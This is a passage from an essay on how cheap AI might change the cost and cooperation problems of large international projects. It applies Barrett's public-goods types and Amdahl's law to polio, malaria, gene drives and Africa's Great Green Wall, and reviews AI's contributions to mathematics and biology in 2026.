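In Pakistan the main obstacle is violence. Nine of the eleven polio cases this year come from one province, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. IANS reports that during a campaign there in early November, gunmen kidnapped four polio workers one day, killed two police officers on their way to guard a team the next, and kidnapped a supervisor the day after. The campaign involved more than 200,000 health workers and ran at the same time as Afghanistan's, according to Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026).

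As long as polio spreads in these two countries, every other country remains exposed. In October 2025, scientists found wild poliovirus in Hamburg's sewage that genetically matched virus from Afghanistan. The oral vaccine can also cause outbreaks. It contains a weakened live virus, which can pass from child to child where fewer than about 80% are vaccinated and slowly change back into a form that paralyses. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is fighting an outbreak of type 2 virus. In *World Polio Day* (Ake, 2026), the WHO's regional director said that nobody had funded the extra vaccination rounds the country needs.

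Money has been a problem throughout. By 2003 the affected countries had spent at least $2.35 billion and outside donors about $3 billion, roughly a fifth of it from Rotary, a private club. Barrett read Rotary's large share as a sign that governments were free-riding. The budget for 2022 to 2029 is $6.9 billion, according to GPEI's *Financial Resource Requirements*. Devex's *Global polio coalition braces for 30% budget cut* reported that the initiative planned to spend $786 million in 2026, down from $1.1 billion the year before, and was $1.7 billion short of its needs up to 2029. Devex has since counted nearly $2 billion in pledges from a summit in Abu Dhabi, which may have narrowed the gap. But the United Kingdom has decided to end its direct funding, according to Levin's *World Polio Day* (2026), a critical article for a British polio charity.

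The countries that have to finish eradicating a disease may also gain the least from doing so. In a 2003 calculation they called preliminary, Barrett and a colleague found that once polio was gone everywhere else, eliminating it at home would be worthwhile for every rich country but not for poor ones. Rich countries could pay to cover the shortfall and still benefit, but most of their benefit comes only when they can stop vaccinating, as they did after smallpox. Stopping is risky with the oral vaccine because its virus can keep circulating and infect children born afterwards. One proposed solution is to switch to the injected vaccine, which contains only killed virus, but Barrett doubted that this would be affordable.

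Memish and Ahmed, who directs the WHO's polio work in the region, write in *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (2026) that the main question is no longer whether the tools exist. They ask for access to every child, lasting political commitment and money. A better vaccine, perhaps one designed by AI, could remove the danger of the live virus, but it wouldn't get vaccinators past checkpoints. Giving families something they want has worked in Pakistan, where in one study, offering other free healthcare along with the drops cut the share of never-vaccinated children nearly in half.

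### Sorting the candidates

Few real projects fit only one type. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats weakest-link and best-effort goods as the two ends of a range. A country that vaccinates 70% of its children hasn't eradicated the disease, but it probably exports fewer infections than one that vaccinates 30%. The table below follows Barrett for eradication, fusion and asteroid defence, and extends his scheme to cases such as software repair.

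| Project | Type | Who has a reason to hold back | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease eradication | Weakest-link | Poor or war-torn countries with more urgent problems | Outside money, and safe access for health workers |
| Outbreak warning | Mostly weakest-link | The country where the outbreak starts | A duty to report, with help for countries that do |
| Open scientific data | Total-effort, with common standards for formats | Whoever holds the most valuable data | Research grants that require publication |
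| Fusion | Best-effort, but too costly for one country to want to pay alone | Countries that can wait and copy the design | Conditional pledges |
| Carbon removal | Total-effort | Nearly everyone | A minimum number of members, and a penalty for staying out |
| Asteroid defence | Best-effort | Everyone except the most capable countries | Agreement on who acts and who pays |
| Repair of widely used open-source software | Best-effort to write the fix, close to weakest-link to install it | Firms that use the code without paying for it, and users who don't update | Paid maintainers and automatic updates |
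| AI safety research | Best-effort to find a method, mutual restraint to use it | Developers who fear losing a race | Open publication, and enforceable limits on all developers |

Outbreak warning depends partly on rules about which diseases countries must report. When the lung disease SARS appeared in China, the authorities kept it secret, and it spread around the world within weeks. Their silence broke no international health rule, because the regulations at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Governments have since revised those rules, but a duty to report is of little use in a country that lacks the laboratories to detect an outbreak.

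The remedy for carbon removal is the least certain one in the table. Barrett thought the trade penalties that worked for ozone would fail for climate, because countries either wouldn't dare to impose them or would wreck the world trading system if they did. The chemicals that deplete ozone were a small part of the economy and had cheap substitutes, while most economic activity produces greenhouse gases. AI that made carbon removal very cheap would weaken this objection, and if the cost fell far enough, a few rich countries might do it themselves.

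Software repair and AI safety research both start with work that one country can do alone, then need other countries to adopt the results, as polio eradication did after one country had produced the vaccines. A single team can write a patch for a program that the whole world uses, but the flaw remains on every computer whose owner doesn't install it. Cheap AI would make the first stage easier to do alone, but the second would still need other countries.

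In 2016 Wulfsohn applied Barrett's scheme to superintelligence that is safe and benefits everyone, assuming that governments would lead its development. He classed the technical work of making it safe as a best-effort project, like asteroid defence, and expected some country to make a serious attempt at it if there was no race. He thought mutual restraint was the harder problem, because countries might race carelessly if they feared the winner would keep the benefits.

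He modeled his solution on the taboo that has kept countries from using nuclear weapons since 1945. That taboo grew partly out of a shared understanding of what nuclear war would do, and he hoped that a similar understanding of superintelligence, perhaps with a treaty, could restrain the few countries able to build it. Instead, companies have led its development. If their systems become cheap, the taboo would have to restrain every state and firm that could afford one, whereas the nuclear taboo has had to restrain only a handful of governments.

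## Which parts of a large project does cheap AI make cheaper?

In a large project, cheap AI directly cuts only the cost of thinking, such as research, design and planning. Call the share of the cost that pays for thinking *f*, and suppose AI makes that thinking *s* times cheaper. The share of the original cost that remains is

(1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel, so the other parts soon take up most of the time.

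| Share of the cost that is thinking | Cost left if thinking is 10 times cheaper | Cost left if it is 100 times cheaper | Cost left if it is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| 99% | 11% | 2% | 1% |

The formula also bears on whether countries need each other. In the earlier example of ten countries that would each gain 8, they need to cooperate only if the project costs between 8 and 80. If it costs 100 at first and AI makes thinking 100 times cheaper, the cost drops below 80 only if thinking was more than about 20% of it, and below 8 only if thinking was more than about 93%. Between those two values, AI makes the project worthwhile but still too expensive for any one country. **The physical work that AI can't make cheaper may be what keeps the partners together.**

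This assumes that the plan stays the same, and a better plan can save much more. Suppose thinking is 20% of the cost of a vaccination campaign and delivering two doses is the other 80%. If AI made the thinking free, the campaign would still cost 80% of the original. If AI also designed a vaccine that needs only one dose, delivery might cost half as much, and the campaign would then cost about 40% of the original.

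### Why time is harder to save

The formula works for time too when the stages follow one another. If a ten-year vaccine programme spends two years on design, six on trials and two on building a factory, and AI makes design 100 times faster, the programme would still take just over eight years. The partners could save two more years by building the factory during the trials, but they would lose the money spent on it if the vaccine failed. A stage can also take a much larger share of the time than of the budget, as with a permit that may cost almost nothing but take three years.

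Experiments cause another delay, because each one often depends on the result of the last. If each round takes a month to grow cells and a question takes 24 rounds to answer, the work takes at least two years, however fast the researchers think. A more intelligent researcher might choose experiments well enough to need only eight rounds, which would save 16 months.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five limits on what extra intelligence can achieve. The table applies them to shared projects.

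| Limit | What it could mean for a shared project | How intelligence might help |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and trial patients respond at their own pace, and concrete takes time to harden | Choose better experiments and run more at once |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more results from particle accelerators | Design better instruments |
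| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can forecast a chaotic system, such as the weather, far ahead | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Trial rules, building permits and people who refuse to take part | Make trials smaller and proposals more acceptable |
| Physical laws | Taking salt out of seawater requires a minimum amount of energy | Get closer to the minimum |

Despite these limits, Amodei expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others and many fail the first time.

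By Amdahl's law, AI can speed up progress tenfold only if it can remove at least 90% of the time that progress now takes. Amodei's best evidence that biology might be like that is CRISPR. Biologists had known about this bacterial defence system since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes, mostly because nobody had thought of it. He also thinks most major discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once.

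But this argument is about discoveries, and a shared project also has to test and deliver them. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. That is plausible, because a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients in its trial. He thinks regulators should have approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in two months instead of nine, but nobody can find out in two months whether a vaccine protects people for five years. He also accepts that whether an infectious disease disappears worldwide depends on poverty and inequality.

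### Could AI do the physical work as well?

Some critics of Amodei's essay think it underestimates AI. They expect systems far more capable than any human genius, and question whether anyone can be confident that such systems couldn't get around slow experiments or cumbersome rules. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks AI will loosen limits that are firm at first, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace animal tests or by improving the trial system. He also imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them through laboratory robots. He and the critics disagree about how quickly and how far the limits would loosen.

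Robots would reduce costs further. Suppose a project's budget is 20% thinking, 40% labour, 30% materials and energy, and 10% permits and consultation. If AI makes thinking 100 times cheaper, 80% of the original cost remains. If robots also make labour five times cheaper, 48% remains. If they then halve the cost of materials and energy by working in mines and power stations, 33% remains, and permits and consultation make up almost a third of the remaining cost.

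These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the optimists care so much about robots. But someone has to build the robots first, using the same scarce materials and the same energy. A robot laboratory can run all night and do a thousand experiments in parallel, though the cells in each experiment still take time to grow.

Consent is a different kind of limit. AI could write a permit application in minutes, translate it for everyone affected and answer their questions. But a public consultation lasts for months partly to give people time to object, and some will. A government could shorten the consultation or ignore the objections. In a shared project, however, it would have to do so on behalf of several countries, and any parliament that objects can withdraw its share of the money.

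### What did AI do for science in 2026?

Mathematics is nearly all thinking, so cheap AI should help it more than almost any other field. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failures took as long as the successes, that is still only about 32 hours for each problem with a published result.

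Checking the results has taken longer. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and the other two relied on it. It revised another 14, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones.

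A Lean proof can also be correct and still differ from the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the written proof.

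In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed the proof with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean code, and computers did most of the checking. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs had accepted the proof.

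Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* reports that the work took about six weeks. But Sutherland expects mathematicians to need years to understand how to apply it, according to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. So AI has made proofs much faster to find, and computers can check some within a day, but people don't learn any faster than before. A number theorist quoted in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

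Lean also can't show what a result is worth. In October OpenAI claimed progress on the Yang-Mills problem, which asks whether a theory physicists use every day has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for a month while they assessed it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, rejects claims that the manuscript solves half the problem.

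Engineers who want to know whether a vaccine or a fusion reactor works have no equivalent of Lean. Simulations help, but eventually someone has to build the thing and test it.

Anthropic's biology laboratory had reached that stage in September. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. This would have taken an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA next to two genes, a pattern that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", though human scientists did all the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what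 the enzyme system does.

Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent Claude was. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, and the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports that the team had studied the system for four years without publishing. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on what users type, that its biologists cannot see users' conversations, and that it knew of no earlier published description.

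If Mestre is right, the discovery is weaker evidence that AI can do original biology. Even if Anthropic is right, the search is only a small part of the work. Suppose the search would have taken a person two months, and turning the discovery into a treatment takes ten years. Cutting the search to a day shortens the whole effort by less than 2%. Amodei could fairly answer that without AI, the search might not have happened for another decade.

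Even though software needs no physical materials, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If Amdahl's law applies exactly, programmers who code 2.8 times as fast but release only 1.3 times as much were spending only about 36% of their time on code. This estimate is rough because 180% was the largest increase and more code isn't always more progress. Downloads didn't rise in step with releases, so some of the extra software may have found few users.

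### Is the best AI actually cheap?

AI of a given quality gets cheaper very quickly. Companies charge for it by the token, a fragment of a word. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) tracks the price of using a model that does as well on a test of general knowledge as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

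Some frontier research is cheap too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results that solve long-standing problems or make substantial progress on them. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company claims to have spent less than $2,000 on tokens for each result but hasn't said how many attempts failed. Anthropic's enzyme search used 210 million tokens, according to 24tv.ua's *Лаборатория Anthropic совершила научный прорыв, что затмевает легендарную технологию CRISPR*. Even at an assumed $25 per million, those tokens would cost about $5,250.

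But harder problems can take many more tokens, so a frontier run can get more expensive even as the price per token falls. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas on the Navier-Stokes problem and then spent about $15 million on computing power to solve it. OpenAI denies the allegations, and Alpöge works for its main rival, so the figure is doubtful.

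The price of AI has a limited effect on the cost of a mostly physical project. If thinking is 20% of the cost, a country whose AI makes thinking ten times cheaper still pays 82% of the original cost, while a country whose AI makes it a hundred times cheaper pays about 80%. A poor government that uses last year's model would therefore lose very little, as long as that model is good enough for the job.

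If the most capable AI isn't for sale, access matters more than price. In late November OpenAI still hadn't released the model behind the 722 manuscripts, so no outside government could buy it. The company does offer 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, and it published the manuscripts under an open licence, so others can use them without the model. A country can likewise use a vaccine that its partner's AI designed without having the AI, but if it doesn't trust the partner, it will want to run its own trial first.

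## How far could AI carry a campaign against malaria or desertification?

We can learn from long efforts at both of Daley's examples, eradicating malaria and reversing desertification. The WHO tried to eradicate malaria between 1955 and 1969 and gave up. Eleven African countries have been trying to restore the dry land south of the Sahara since 2007 and are far behind schedule. Cheap AI could help both efforts by making research cheaper, but it could help much more by finding better methods.

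### Why the first malaria campaign failed

The parasite *Plasmodium* causes malaria, and mosquitoes carry it from person to person. DDT, an insecticide the US Army first used against malaria in the Second World War, made eradication look feasible because it went on killing mosquitoes for six months or more after it was sprayed on a wall. Workers had to repeat earlier indoor sprays every week. In 1955 the WHO's assembly approved the Global Malaria Eradication Programme. Supporters were in a hurry because mosquitoes in Greece had begun to resist DDT in 1951.

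*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) traces the programme's failure largely to overconfidence. The planners assumed they already knew all they needed to, so they thought further research was unnecessary and tried to prevent local changes to the plan. Programmes stopped draining marshes, and even antimalarial drugs were at first considered unnecessary. The WHO trained new specialists, preferably young ones, because the old ones kept adapting the method to local conditions. Yet nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa, and critics said so at the meeting that approved the programme.

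Mosquitoes in southern Mexico avoided sprayed surfaces, and in some countries the parasite became resistant to the drug chloroquine. The United States, which had supplied more than 85% of the money in the WHO's special malaria account, stopped contributing in 1963. Sri Lanka had been a model for other countries, but its monitoring system failed to react to four years of worsening figures before a large epidemic in 1968 and 1969. In 1969 the assembly accepted that many countries could only control malaria for the time being. According to *The Global Health System*, the programme had still achieved a good deal in 25 countries, most of them islands or relatively rich.

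AI might have warned of an epidemic in Sri Lanka, where 30 years of experience had shown how often epidemics returned. It might also have drawn up a different plan for each district, which would have suited the disease better. Nájera and colleagues doubt that a single strategy could solve the problem in any country where malaria persists. But governments could also use AI to write one very detailed plan and then forbid anyone to depart from it. The planners of 1955 ignored their experts, and they might have ignored advice from AI even if it was better.

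### Malaria today, and who pays for it

*Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes the WHO's definitions, in which elimination means ending local transmission in one area and eradication means ending infection permanently worldwide. The WHO has now certified elimination in 47 countries. Worldwide, though, malaria infected about 282 million people in 2024 and killed 610,000, according to the WHO's briefing on its *World Malaria Report 2025*. About 95% of the deaths were in the WHO's African region, and three-quarters of the people who died there were children under five. There were 64 cases for every 1,000 people at risk, up from 59 in 2015 and against a target of 18.

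The WHO *World malaria report 2025* (2025) puts spending on malaria control in 2024 at $3.9 billion, about $5.4 billion less than the $9.3 billion a year that the WHO's strategy called for by 2025. Governments of countries with malaria paid 44% of the total and the United States paid 36%. In 2025 the United States suspended or cancelled many of its global health projects, so the campaign again lost much of its largest donor's support.

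Underfunding is especially wasteful when a country is close to eliminating malaria. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, the largest international channel for malaria money, notes that a country that has eliminated the disease can keep it out for a fraction of what it used to spend (Sands, 2025, *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*). Yet the WHO's scheme for countries close to elimination has had no funding since 2024. Cases in those countries rose by 52% that year, mostly because of a surge in the Comoros.

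### What would eradication cost?

Nobody has a firm figure for the cost of eradicating malaria. Mills, Lubell and Hanson (2008), in *Malaria eradication*, found cost estimates scanty and hard to compare. In 2015 the Gates Foundation and the UN's special envoy for malaria estimated that eradication by 2040 would cost $90 billion to $120 billion, about $4 billion to $5 billion a year. But Patouillard, Griffin and colleagues (2017), in *Global investment targets for malaria control and elimination between 2016 and 2030*, calculated that just cutting cases and deaths by 90% would take $8.7 billion a year by 2030, with a plausible range of $6.0 billion to $12.3 billion. The WHO has since raised that target to $10.3 billion. The 2015 estimate looks optimistic, even though costs might fall later in a long campaign.

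Research is a small part of the cost of fighting malaria. The WHO estimates that research needs about $851 million a year, on top of the $9.3 billion needed for work in the field. Research spending in 2024 was $736 million, much closer to its target than field spending is.

The split between spending on goods and spending on delivery is harder to determine. *Malaria*, a review of progress from 2000 to 2015, reports that nets, drugs, tests and spraying supplies took 82% of international malaria spending in 2014. That figure leaves out what countries with malaria spend on their own clinics and staff, so it understates the cost of delivery. The unit costs that Patouillard and colleagues used give a better idea. A net cost $3.72 to buy, shipping and insurance added 20%, and distribution within the country added 48%, so getting the net to a household made up about 40% of the final cost. For a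 preventive dose during pregnancy, the tablets cost 17 cents and giving them to the woman cost 44 cents. Near elimination, when health workers have to trace the source of every infection, investigating a single case cost $290.

### What AI could do, and what would still take years

Malaria research has to continue because parasites and mosquitoes keep evolving resistance to drugs and insecticides. The WHO reports resistance to pyrethroids, the standard insecticides on bed nets, in 48 of the 53 countries that monitored it between 2020 and 2024. Four African countries have confirmed partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the standard treatment, and four more suspect it. Gavi's *7 things you need know about state malaria today* describes the first combination treatment without artemisinin, ganaplacide-lumefantrine. AI that could design several such drugs in advance, each attacking the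 parasite in a different way, would be very valuable.

AI already helps with malaria vaccine design. A team at the University of Oxford used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to help determine the structure of a protein that the malaria parasite needs to develop inside a mosquito. A vaccine against that protein could stop vaccinated people from infecting mosquitoes.

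Researchers would still have to test an AI-designed malaria vaccine on volunteers. RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, entered its main trial in 2009, and the WHO recommended it for wide use only in 2021. The WHO recommended the second, R21, in 2023, about two and a half years after its main trial began, so much of the delay for RTS,S was avoidable. The rest was harder to avoid, because researchers have to follow children through whole malaria seasons.

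AI could also track drug resistance. Health workers take blood from patients, laboratories sequence the parasite's genes, and AI could spot a dangerous mutation and predict where it will spread. Governments could then change drugs before treatment fails. But even a superintelligent AI could do little without blood samples, and collection is at risk. allAfrica's *World Malaria Day* reports that at least 21 countries have cancelled or cut back key malaria work such as surveillance.

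Better targeting could save money sooner. Only 47% of people at risk in sub-Saharan Africa slept under a treated net in 2024, and indoor spraying protected just 1.3% of people at risk worldwide. AI could combine maps, rainfall and clinic records to decide which villages to spray and where to send the newer nets that still kill resistant mosquitoes. It could also handle paperwork. *Rethinking malaria* attributes unspent Global Fund grants to weak data systems, slow procurement and a lack of staff. AI could probably fix much of the first two, but clinics would still need nurses to give injections.

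The vaccine programme depends heavily on those nurses. As countries scaled up the RTS,S vaccine, between 63% and 75% of children received three doses, but only 33% to 53% received the fourth. Money also limits the programme. Gavi had lowered its target from 85% to 70% of eligible children in the worst-affected areas. allAfrica's *Gavi Seeks Sh28bn Grant to Expand Malaria Vaccination in Africa* reports that a grant of up to $214 million would restore the higher target if Gavi's board approves it this month.

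Suriname eliminated malaria in 2021. Its last cases were mostly among gold miners, many of them migrants who moved between countries. The government recruited community workers from the mining camps, offered free tests and treatment regardless of legal status, and worked with Brazil and French Guiana. AI could have suggested all of this, but the miners would still have had to trust the people testing and treating them, and the three governments would still have had to cooperate. In Thailand, by contrast, cases of the deadliest type of malaria rose by 35% in 2024, mainly along the border with Myanmar, where a civil war continues.

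### How much cheaper would the campaign be?

The WHO's targets for research and field work total $10.15 billion a year, of which research is about 8%. The table applies Amdahl's law, the cost rule from the previous section, under two assumptions.

| Assumption | Research | Field work | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | $0.85 billion | $9.30 billion | $10.15 billion | – |
| AI makes research 100 times cheaper | $0.01 billion | $9.30 billion | $9.31 billion | 8% |
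| AI also finds tools that halve the cost of field work | $0.01 billion | $4.65 billion | $4.66 billion | 54% |

The first saving is worth about $840 million a year, which would fill less than a sixth of the funding gap. Even that figure is too high, because much of the research budget pays for trials. But some of the field budget pays for planning. If planning is a tenth of the field budget and also becomes 100 times cheaper, the saving rises to about 17%.

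The second assumption, that field work costs half as much, makes a far bigger difference. The world spent about $4.6 billion on malaria control and research in 2024, and under this assumption the same budget would nearly cover the whole plan. The targets are in 2021 dollars, so the true cost would be somewhat higher. I made up the figure of half, but nets that lasted twice as long or a vaccine that needed one dose instead of four would be steps towards it. The plan aims for a 90% reduction. Eliminating the remaining cases, which cost $290 each to investigate, would take more money.

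### Gene drives

A gene drive, a piece of DNA that far more offspring inherit than an ordinary gene, could cut delivery costs much further because the mosquitoes would spread it by breeding. A mosquito passes on one of its two copies of each chromosome, so a new gene on one copy normally reaches half its offspring. A gene drive can use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut the other copy at the matching spot. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

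If a gene drive works perfectly, doesn't harm its carriers and spreads through a population that mates at random, the share of the mosquitoes' gene pool without the drive, *w*, is squared each generation. A drive that starts at 1% of the gene pool therefore reaches about 92% after eight generations, as *w* falls from 0.99 to 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%. An ordinary gene that started at 1% and had no effect on survival would still be at about 1%.

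Researchers can use a gene drive to make mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite, or to reduce their numbers. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London tested the second approach in laboratory cages, with a drive that disrupts a gene females need to develop normally. The drive spread to every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations collapsed. Wild populations are far larger and more varied, and some mosquitoes may carry mutations that block the drive.

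Malaria is normally a weakest-link problem, like polio. A gene drive would make it more like a best-effort project, since one country could release the modified mosquitoes and its neighbours would benefit without paying. But the neighbours couldn't opt out, because mosquitoes fly across borders and the wind can carry some of them much further. If the drive harmed an ecosystem or let another disease-carrying insect take the mosquitoes' place, every country in the region would be affected, and nobody has a proven way to remove a drive from the wild.

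So gene drives largely remove the free-riding problem but replace it with a problem of consent. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, requires governments to notify and consult their neighbours about accidental releases that may cause serious harm across a border, but it doesn't give those neighbours a veto. A responsible release in Burkina Faso would need the agreement of its six neighbours and probably of countries beyond them.

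In practice, even the first country's consent did not last. Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College and funded mostly by the Gates Foundation, had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012. It planned to approach gene drives in stages. In 2019 it released sterile male mosquitoes, and on 11 August 2025, with approval from the national regulators, it released males engineered to have mostly male offspring. Neither kind carried a gene drive. A week later the authorities sealed the project's facilities, and the military government then ended the project and ordered its samples destroyed. Local campaigners had called the technology unpredictable and ethically troubling. Target Malaria replied that it had followed the country's laws throughout.

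AI could design a safer gene drive, perhaps one that dies out after a set number of generations, and predict its effects on other species. That would answer some objections, but it wouldn't settle who may release the mosquitoes or whether villagers should trust a foreign laboratory. Other governments are more willing. Zawya's *Declining funding undermines Africa’s vision to eliminate malaria* reports that Tanzania's president praised gene-drive research at the country's Ifakara Health Institute as African science for an African problem. Local ownership of the research may matter as much as how well the drive is designed.

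Burkina Faso has meanwhile made progress with the tools it already had. Its reported malaria deaths fell from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The drop shows that old methods can still achieve a lot when health workers manage to apply them, but 7.3 million cases remain, and one good year doesn't prove that the country can do without gene drives.

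### Africa's Great Green Wall

Desertification is the loss of fertile land in dry regions, mostly through drought, overgrazing, tree-felling and exhausted soil. In 2007 the African Union launched the Great Green Wall to reverse it across the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The project began as a plan for a strip of trees about 8,000 kilometres long, from Senegal to Djibouti, and has since become many separate projects that include farms, pasture and water management. It aims to restore 100 million hectares by 2030, about three times the area of Germany, and to create 10 million jobs.

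By 2020 the countries had restored about 4 million hectares inside the Great Green Wall's official zone, or 4% of the target, according to the UN Convention to Combat Desertification, which supports the project. Including related projects elsewhere in the same countries, the total was nearly 18 million. Both figures rely heavily on reports from national agencies, which may count a hectare as restored once workers have planted or fenced it. The figures don't measure how much of that land was still green five years later.

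Money has been slow to arrive. The UN body estimated in 2020 that finishing the job would take at least another $33 billion. Donors pledged about $19 billion at or soon after a summit in January 2021, but by March 2023 they had paid out only about $2.5 billion of it.

Chris Reij, a Dutch geographer who has worked in the Sahel since the 1970s, told *Smithsonian* magazine in 2016 that at least 80% of the trees planted around the Sahara since the early 1980s had died. Seedlings need water and protection from goats for several years, but planting campaigns often end once the saplings are in the ground.

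### Letting the trees grow back

Farmers in southern Niger adopted a cheaper method that needs no seedlings. Many of their fields still contain the living roots and stumps of felled trees, which send up shoots every year. Farmers used to clear these before sowing. In 1983 the Australian agronomist Tony Rinaudo began persuading them to choose a few stems on each stump, prune the rest and keep animals away. The roots are already deep, so the stems grow quickly and usually survive. The trees shelter crops from the wind and provide firewood and fodder.

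Reij and two colleagues estimated in 2009 that this farmer-managed regrowth had spread over about 5 million hectares of Niger. That is more than the whole Great Green Wall had restored in its official zone by 2020, and most of the regrowth happened without a large project. Rain also returned after the droughts of the 1970s and 1980s, so the regrowth was not all due to the farmers.

Regrowth costs roughly $20 a hectare, because farmers do most of the work. At that price, restoring the 96 million hectares that remained in 2020 would cost about $1.9 billion, less than donors had paid out by March 2023. The actual cost would be higher, since some land has no living stumps and some needs earthworks to hold water. Still, the gap between this estimate and $33 billion suggests that choosing the right method could save far more money than making planning cheaper.

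For decades, the law held back regrowth. French colonial rules, which Niger kept after independence, treated trees as state property, so a farmer who looked after a tree could be fined for cutting it. Enforcement weakened in the mid-1980s and farmers began to treat the trees in their fields as their own, but Niger didn't give them clearer legal rights until 2020. Disputes over land rights also arise on pasture, where a fence that protects young trees can shut out herders who have grazed their animals there for generations.

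AI is most useful against desertification as a way to measure progress. In 2020 researchers used machine learning to find more than 1.8 billion trees in satellite images of West Africa's Sahara and Sahel. If they repeated the count every year, donors could pay for trees that survive instead of seedlings planted. AI could also identify fields that still have living roots, choose species that suit the soil, and advise farmers by phone in their own languages. It can't keep goats away from saplings or make donors pay what they pledged, and although it could map competing claims to land, a court or village council would still have to decide between them.

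### What the two campaigns have in common, and where they differ

Both campaigns have received far less money than their plans require, and both depend on the cooperation of local people. A mother can decline to bring her child for a fourth dose of malaria vaccine, and a farmer can plough up tree shoots. AI can make these choices less likely by improving the vaccine or making the trees more profitable.

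New science matters more for malaria than for desertification, because parasites and mosquitoes will eventually become resistant to today's drugs and insecticides. Farmers in the Sahel already have a cheap method of fighting desertification that works on much of their land, and spreading it depends largely on law, persuasion and local effort. Superintelligence might discover a better method.

The campaigns also differ in what they offer a country that acts alone. Georgia had been free of malaria for decades when the disease returned in 2002 and infected 474 people. No country can stop guarding against malaria while others still have it, which gives each a reason to help the rest. A farmer in Niger, by contrast, keeps most of the benefit of her trees even if Chad restores nothing. This makes regrowth easier to carry out than the malaria campaign, but it also gives governments less reason to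 work together.

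## Why did some large science projects deliver and others fail?

Malaria eradication and the Great Green Wall both fell far short of their plans, as most large projects do. The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg calls this the "iron law of megaprojects", where a megaproject is one that costs roughly a billion dollars or more. His overview, *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), reports that nine out of ten go over budget, that overruns of up to 50% after inflation are common, and that the record had not improved in 70 years.

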